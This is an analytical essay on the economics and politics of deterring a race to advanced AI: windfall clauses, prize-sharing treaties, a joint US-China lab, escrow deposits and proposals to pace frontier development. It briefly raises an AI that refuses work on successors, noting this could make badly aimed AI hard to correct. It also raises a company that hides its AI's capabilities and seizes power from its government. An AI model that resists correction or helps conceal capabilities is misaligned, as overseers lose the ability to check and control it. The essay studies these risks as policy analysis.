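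The suggested payments work like income tax brackets. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. In the paper's example, a company that earns $5 trillion in a world economy of $268 trillion would owe $488 billion. Signing early is cheap because a company is unlikely to win. For a company with a 1% chance of earning that much by 2060 and every year thereafter, the whole commitment would cost about $650 million in today's terms. By comparison, the largest corporate donor of 2015 gave $447 million in that year alone.

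*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows how such a pledge could slow a race. In its model, companies trade safety for speed, and the leader cuts safety as far as it must to stay in front. Suppose complete safety would slow the leader by five times its head start, and the leader considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. It will then accept an 80% risk of disaster. Now suppose every company has pledged five-sixths of the prize to good causes, and each values a donated dollar at 80 cents. Losing is now much less bad for the leader, because the donations happen whoever wins. The leader can be completely safe and expect what it values at 83% of the prize, instead of 20%.

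The pledge has no effect on a company that sees no value in the donations. Bova and colleagues find that other companies would usually still prefer to have the clause after learning who is ahead, though the leader would prefer a weaker one. This makes it plausible that they would stay in the scheme during the race, but it does not show that the winner would pay. A company that has already won safely gains nothing more from the pledge and would lose money by honouring it. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that such a company might even have the power to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

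It might not need that power. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, a law student's analysis of the clause under English law, argues that breaking it would usually be cheaper than paying. If the company in the example above had a 60% chance of losing in court and paying the full $488 billion, refusing would save it about $195 billion on average, before legal fees. Judges might also dismiss the lost donations as "remote speculation". Or the company could sell its technology to a buyer who had never signed the clause. The paper suggests promising a special class of shares instead of cash, since courts are more willing to order a company to hand over something unique.

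The clause could also make winning more attractive to the people in charge. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, argues that the clause would mainly benefit companies' managers and further concentrate wealth and power. An independent trust could reduce that risk by deciding who gets the money.

No major AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest in 2019, when it capped its early investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, which opposed the company's later plans to restructure, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying in 2020 that all future value was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have". OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025 and removed the cap. Its charitable foundation kept a 26% stake and, as Nolan (2025) reported, committed $25 billion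 to health and to helping society cope with AI. That sum is fixed, but the foundation already owns the stake, which would grow in value with the prize.

Campaigners have since turned to broader schemes. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, describes a Windfall Trust, a fund in which everyone on earth would hold a share. The trust now helps governments prepare for economic disruption, according to its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*. Governments can tax a company that ignores its pledges, though O'Keefe and colleagues note that most taxes are national, while the effects of automation would cross borders. Neither taxes nor charity would do much to reassure a rival government, which would want its own share.

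### How much would the loser have to get?

Tan makes the windfall clause into a treaty that pays whoever comes second. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the side that deploys AGI second now receives a share *S* of its value *V*, provided the AI is safe, and the first receives the rest. The damage from a catastrophe still hits both alike and drops out. Going first is therefore better than going second by:

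(1 − 2*S*) × π × *V* − *I*

As before, π is the chance that the AI is safe and *I* is the cost of deploying it. At an equal split the first term vanishes and nobody gains by rushing. To delay deployment until it benefits both sides together, the loser's share must be at least:

*S*\* = (1 − π) × *D* / (*I* + 2 × (1 − π) × *D*)

With the earlier figures (*I* = 1, *D* = 100 and π = 0.8), this is 20/41, or 49%, which is almost an equal split. If the AI were 99% likely to be safe, a third would be enough, because there would be less danger to prevent.

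Sharing the prize makes deposits far more practical. The next table uses Tan's formula to show, for a prize of 1,000, the deposit that would stop a side from rushing if rushing were certain to forfeit it.

| Loser's share | Deposit needed |
|---|---|
| None | 799 |
| 25% | 399 |
| 40% | 159 |
| 45% | 79 |
| 49% | 15 |

If everything a side owns is worth 100, it can in principle cover the deposit once the loser's share reaches about 44%.

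Sharing the benefits could also make the last stage of a race more stable. Reliable inspections reduce tension while neither side is close to AGI, but Tan warns that they may increase it later. A country that sees its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe AI of its own at once. It would have less reason to do this if it expected almost half the benefits anyway.

But these figures assume that the winner pays. After winning, it has 1,000 and owes its rival 490. It would keep that 490 by breaking its promise, so a deposit meant to enforce the payment would also have to be worth 490, almost five times what the winner owned before the race. The deposit of 15 stops a side from rushing only if both sides already trust that the winner will pay. Without that trust, each side expects nothing if it loses, and the required deposit goes back up to 799.

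Tan's treaty redistributes the gains after one side has won, when the winner is hardest to compel. This is again Fearon's problem of the rising state. Sharing something earlier, while each side can still respond to the other, would avoid this problem.

### Building AI together

Goldstein and Salib have a proposal of this kind. A country can copy an AI model for next to nothing, so the leader in a race could let its rival catch up instantly by handing over its best model. A bare promise to do so is not credible, because the leader could keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, therefore want the two countries to merge leading companies into a single laboratory that is better than any other in the world. (They suggest joining OpenAI and DeepSeek as "OpenSeek".)

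The American and Chinese governments would put their AI investments into a joint project, which would recruit the best researchers from each country. The project would produce one base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions. The two countries would also split the chips for running the models roughly equally, since an excellent model is of little use to a country that can run only a ten-thousandth as many copies as its rival.

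The great advantage of a joint laboratory is that neither country has to hand over part of its winnings to the other, because each receives every new model as the laboratory finishes it. If one country walked out, both would have the same model and similar numbers of chips, so its chance of winning would be close to even. That is far below the 92% at which a side abandons an equal split in Forethought's example. Goldstein and Salib also point out that a joint laboratory, unlike a ban, would not require either country to give up better medicine and faster growth, and that it could work more carefully because it would not have to race anyone.

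A defector would need a second, secret laboratory that could beat the best one in the world. The secret laboratory would start with the joint laboratory's latest model and whatever the defector's researchers had learned there, so it would need only to add something the other side lacked. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden chips, and both governments would have to be sure that the best researchers were not quietly going home.

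Splitting the chips is the part that most directly prevents dominance, and it is probably the hardest to negotiate. The country with more chips would have to give up an existing advantage in return for protection against one its rival might gain. The United States still restricts which advanced chips China can buy, so an equal split would be a sharp change of policy. The arrangement also would not reassure other countries, which would face two dominant powers that had pooled their best people.

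### AI that refuses to help

A country could instead give up the ability to use a decisive advantage. It might still get far ahead, but its rival would have less to fear. Patell and Guest consider applying their foreclosure guarantees to what American AI could or would do. The United States might build systems that lacked the abilities most useful for domination, such as designing radically new weapons. Or its systems might have these abilities but always refuse to use them to threaten another country's survival, whoever gave the order.

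A reliable guarantee of this kind would remove the prize without the need for a deposit. But developers cannot yet make AI refuse reliably, and users often find ways around the restrictions on current systems. A rival would also need proof that the guarantee covered every known system and that there were no secret ones. Leaving out dangerous abilities is hard too, because they may come with general intelligence. A system that only did scientific research could still invent something that the military later turned into a weapon.

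The guarantee must also carry over to the next generation of AI. A system that refuses to help conquer anyone might still help build a successor that will. Patell and Guest consider having each system refuse to work on successors that lack the guarantee. If that worked, the guarantee could outlast the government that made it. But this approach could also make AI with badly chosen goals very hard to correct, and somebody could use the same technique to lock in malicious rules.

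### Weapons that cannot strike first

A narrower approach is to limit the weapons themselves. Patell and Guest take the idea of an "active shield" from the engineer Eric Drexler's work in the 1980s. An active shield is a weapon with built-in limits on attacking. It might fire only after detecting an enemy attack, for example. Nuclear weapons already have locks that prevent unauthorised firing, but these restrain individuals, not the government that owns the weapons.

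Such shields would have to make up most of a country's arsenal, or the country could attack with its other weapons. Rivals would need to check that nobody had removed the limits or was building replacements without them. The shields would also have to be hard to fool, because their owner might fake an enemy attack to unlock them, and an enemy might conceal a real one to keep them locked. Patell and Guest think geographical limits would be easier to make reliable. A missile that switched itself off on entering another country's airspace would need to detect only its location, not who had started the war.

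Even imperfect shields could help. An attacker has to disable nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once, so a modest chance that its own weapons will lock could make a first strike too risky. But shields would not prevent economic domination, because a winner that outgrew everyone else, as in Davidson's scenario, would never need to fire its weapons.

Automatic degradation leaves the weapons free but disables the attacker's own key assets, such as its data centres, after a first strike. Patell and Guest observe that an enemy would have to fake an attack to trick this system, whereas tricking a shield means hiding a real one. The parties could limit the harm from a false alarm by locking the assets for a fixed period instead of destroying them, but a shorter lock would also penalise a real attacker less.

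The penalty may come too late because it follows the attack. A country with a decisive advantage could win before the loss of those assets mattered, or it could build new systems without the mechanism before attacking. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a more speculative trigger that reacts when a country builds AI outside the scheme. The penalty would then come before anyone had won, while the country still depended on its existing systems and could not be sure the new ones would succeed. But someone would have to detect the secret project in time, and the government running the project would have to be unable to tamper with the mechanism.

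## Is the answer different for companies than for states?

The strongest objections to escrow assume that nobody can overrule the winner. But a company is subject to a government that can seize its assets, revoke its permission to operate and prosecute its managers. As long as that government stays stronger, the company cannot win the kind of dominance that makes a great power so hard to deter. Even if it became the richest company in history, the government could tax its profits, break it up or take over its AI.

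### What a government can take

A company's deposit could be smaller if the government could confiscate its AI. Suppose a company would gain $100 billion from a forbidden project and auditors have an 80% chance of catching it. If the company kept its gain and lost only its deposit when caught, as in Becker's condition, the deposit would have to exceed $125 billion to deter the project. If the government also confiscated the AI, the company would profit only when it escaped detection, and a deposit of just over $25 billion would be enough.

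The largest developers could probably find that much. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that in September 2026 Anthropic's leaked investor prospectus laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was then seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

Shares would make a better deposit for a company than for a state, because a company cannot pass a law cancelling them. Suppose breaking the rules would make a company ten times as valuable. To deter this, a cash deposit would have to be worth nine times the whole company, far above Shavell's wealth ceiling. But owners who were certain to forfeit more than 90% of their shares would end up worse off than if the company had complied.

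This works only if forfeiture is close to certain. With an 80% chance of forfeiture, even owners who had staked every share would gain on average, because a 20% chance of keeping shares worth ten times as much is worth twice what they have now. A version of Friedman's hostage problem also arises, because a government that would receive 90% of the winning company might quietly welcome the breach. The shares should therefore probably go to somebody else.

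Managers may own few of the shares they put at risk, so the threat of prosecution could matter more to them than losing those shares. That threat does not shrink as the company gets richer.

### Eight minutes of revenue

Existing penalties are tiny by comparison. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, as The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026), so it took in $1 million about every eight minutes. The fine may get companies to publish documents and report incidents, as intended, but it would not deter anyone from racing.

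In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, released in June 2026, Anthropic asks for stronger government powers, including the ability to "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Penalties would depend on a company's global annual revenue and rise for repeat violations, according to a summary on besthub.dev.

That same month, the US government showed how much more it could do. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which stayed off the market until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice, although President Trump's June executive order on AI disclaimed any licensing requirement.

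The table compares the RAISE Act fine with three larger losses, using Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The losses in the last three rows are hypothetical.

| Loss | Approximate size | Time Anthropic needs to take in that much |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum RAISE Act fine for a first violation | $1 million | 8 minutes |
| 1% of annual revenue | $680 million | 4 days |
| All sales for 19 days | $3.5 billion | 19 days |
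| 5% of a company worth $2 trillion | $100 billion | 18 months |

Anthropic must have lost much less than $3.5 billion in June, since its revenue was lower then and customers could still buy models other than the two withdrawn ones. But even a loss of a tenth of that amount would have been 350 times the maximum fine.

Withdrawing an AI product hurts a company that wants to sell it, but does not by itself stop the company from using the AI for research. A company close to a decisive breakthrough might accept a few months without sales. To stop the research, the government would have to control what happens inside the company's data centres.

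### When the government would not collect

A government may want its companies to win. Basu describes Trump as increasingly treating American dominance in AI as central to his legacy. On 29 September 2026 Trump and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". A government with these priorities would be reluctant to confiscate the deposit of the company most likely to beat China. Automatic forfeiture would not solve this, because the same government could change the law behind it.

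A government may also need the company too much to punish it. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Singer points out that AI companies have become central partners in American national security, despite Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon earlier in the year. The June withdrawal shows that Washington will still act against a company it relies on, at least for a few weeks. That could become harder as agencies build more of their work around one company's models, though buying from several companies would help.

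The hardest case is a company that overtakes its government. The company would start out weak, because the police could arrest its staff and the government could cut the power to its data centres. It would have to hide what its AI could do until neither threat worked, which might be possible if it kept its best models unreleased. Katzke and Futerman warn that the few people in charge of a superintelligence could overthrow their own government. For those people the prize would be political power, and no deposit of shares would outweigh it. A company could also outgrow the government of a small country long before it outgrew that of the United States, so it matters where companies put their data centres.

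### A promise to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement describing "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI development. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

Dario Amodei's call for slower development followed on 12 September. The four biggest AI developers had all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*).

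The firm commitments were much narrower than the headlines suggested. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) set out three steps but committed Anthropic only to the first, giving outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and report incidents. The second step, common standards and limits on the pace of AI among companies in democratic countries, needed support from the rest of the industry and probably from government. The third needed agreement with authoritarian governments.

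Leicht, Singer's co-author, explains that the companies had not agreed on what counted as a slower pace or how to check it, and that the government would have to turn any agreement into law to stop companies from defecting. Until then, a company that broke its word would mainly risk its reputation. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer defected, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

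By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, then proposed legislation that would include such evaluators and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own development. A law would matter because a company can withdraw voluntary access. A reader commented on the AI Futures Project's blog that a company might cooperate while the findings caused it little trouble, then narrow access once an audit threatened its training plans. Another reader replied that bank examiners have a legal right of entry that banks cannot really refuse. Even without such a law, a company could post a deposit that it would lose if it shut its evaluators out. Escrow suits this commitment well because a breach would be easy to detect.

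### Could competitors hold each other's deposits?

On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. They allege that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs do not mind each company slowing down on its own but object to competitors doing it together.

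Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that companies did not need to wait for an exemption, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Hanley and Rao (2026), who are critics of the industry, call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

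The suit is a problem for any private escrow between AI companies. If companies can be sued for public statements of support, a contract under which competitors fined each other for moving too fast would be much easier to challenge. A court that found the contract illegal would presumably refuse to enforce the forfeiture. A deposit required by law should avoid this, and the plaintiffs say they do not object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption.

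### Rules for slowing down at home

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares three ways to enforce safety rules, each suggested by the head of a company in July. Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind preferred an industry-funded standards body whose voluntary reviews could later become a condition for selling AI. Altman proposed a US-led international forum that would use access to advanced models and markets as leverage. Under each proposal, a company could lose access to customers or technology rather than a sum of money.

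The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways for the US government to slow its own companies. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

A longer-lasting rule would reserve perhaps 70% of a company's computing power for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making AI more capable. Companies would have to publish the code and results of the safety research, with limited exceptions, so a company that used that 25% to make its AI more capable would pay for all the work and share the benefits with every competitor.

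This puts something of value at risk without a deposit, because the company stands to lose a secret. The more valuable the discovery, the more it loses. But a company that meant to cheat would do the work elsewhere and not publish it. Secretly diverting another 5% of its computing power would double the amount it could use to make AI more capable, so auditors would have to notice fairly small discrepancies.

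Another proposal would let companies use an AI system for AI research only if the system had finished training at least nine months earlier. Like the pause, this is a plain prohibition, so a company that broke it would lose nothing unless the government added a penalty.

Lifland and colleagues would prefer a limit on risk, if a government could run it well. Outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's work, and the company would have to keep it below, for example, a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month. (American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour.) A company above the limit would have to make its work safer or slow down, so it would be staking its freedom to keep developing AI. The system's weakness is that the estimates depend on judgment, so companies would press assessors for low ones, and a government could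 use high ones to punish a company it disliked.

None of the four proposals includes a deposit, though a government could attach one to any of them. One of the blog's readers mentions a proposal by Trout, Kvist and Dattani that is closer to escrow. The AI companies would own a mutual insurer that also enforced safety standards, so each company would have money at stake in its competitors' behaviour and a reason to watch them. The reader adds that required capital or insurance is available even if a victim never sues. Ordinary liability depends on a lawsuit, which is one reason to agree with Mowshowitz's view in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that liability is vital but not enough on its own.

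It is unclear whether the US government could impose such rules quickly. Lifland and colleagues think it could already, with little preparation, require companies to slow down. A reader objected that no existing statute mentions limits on computing power or AI capabilities, and estimated that a new statute would take four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days. The June withdrawal suggests that officials can find a legal tool when they want one, but a rule that restricted companies' research for years would probably face a stronger court challenge.

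### Beyond the border

Even perfect control over American companies would not bind China. Lifland and colleagues estimate the American lead at about four to eight months. They think China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American models and algorithms. Slowing down at home could gain roughly a year, compared with years or even decades under an international agreement. Beijing dismissed the September calls as "fearmongering", though Singer thinks its position could change if Chinese companies saw signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

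Washington could let its companies speed up again if China came close to overtaking them. That makes a domestic slowdown less risky for the United States, but it also means that China cannot rely on the slowdown lasting. The US government would hold the companies' deposits and could return them as soon as it decided to race. To reassure Beijing, the United States would have to deposit something of its own that it could not take back.
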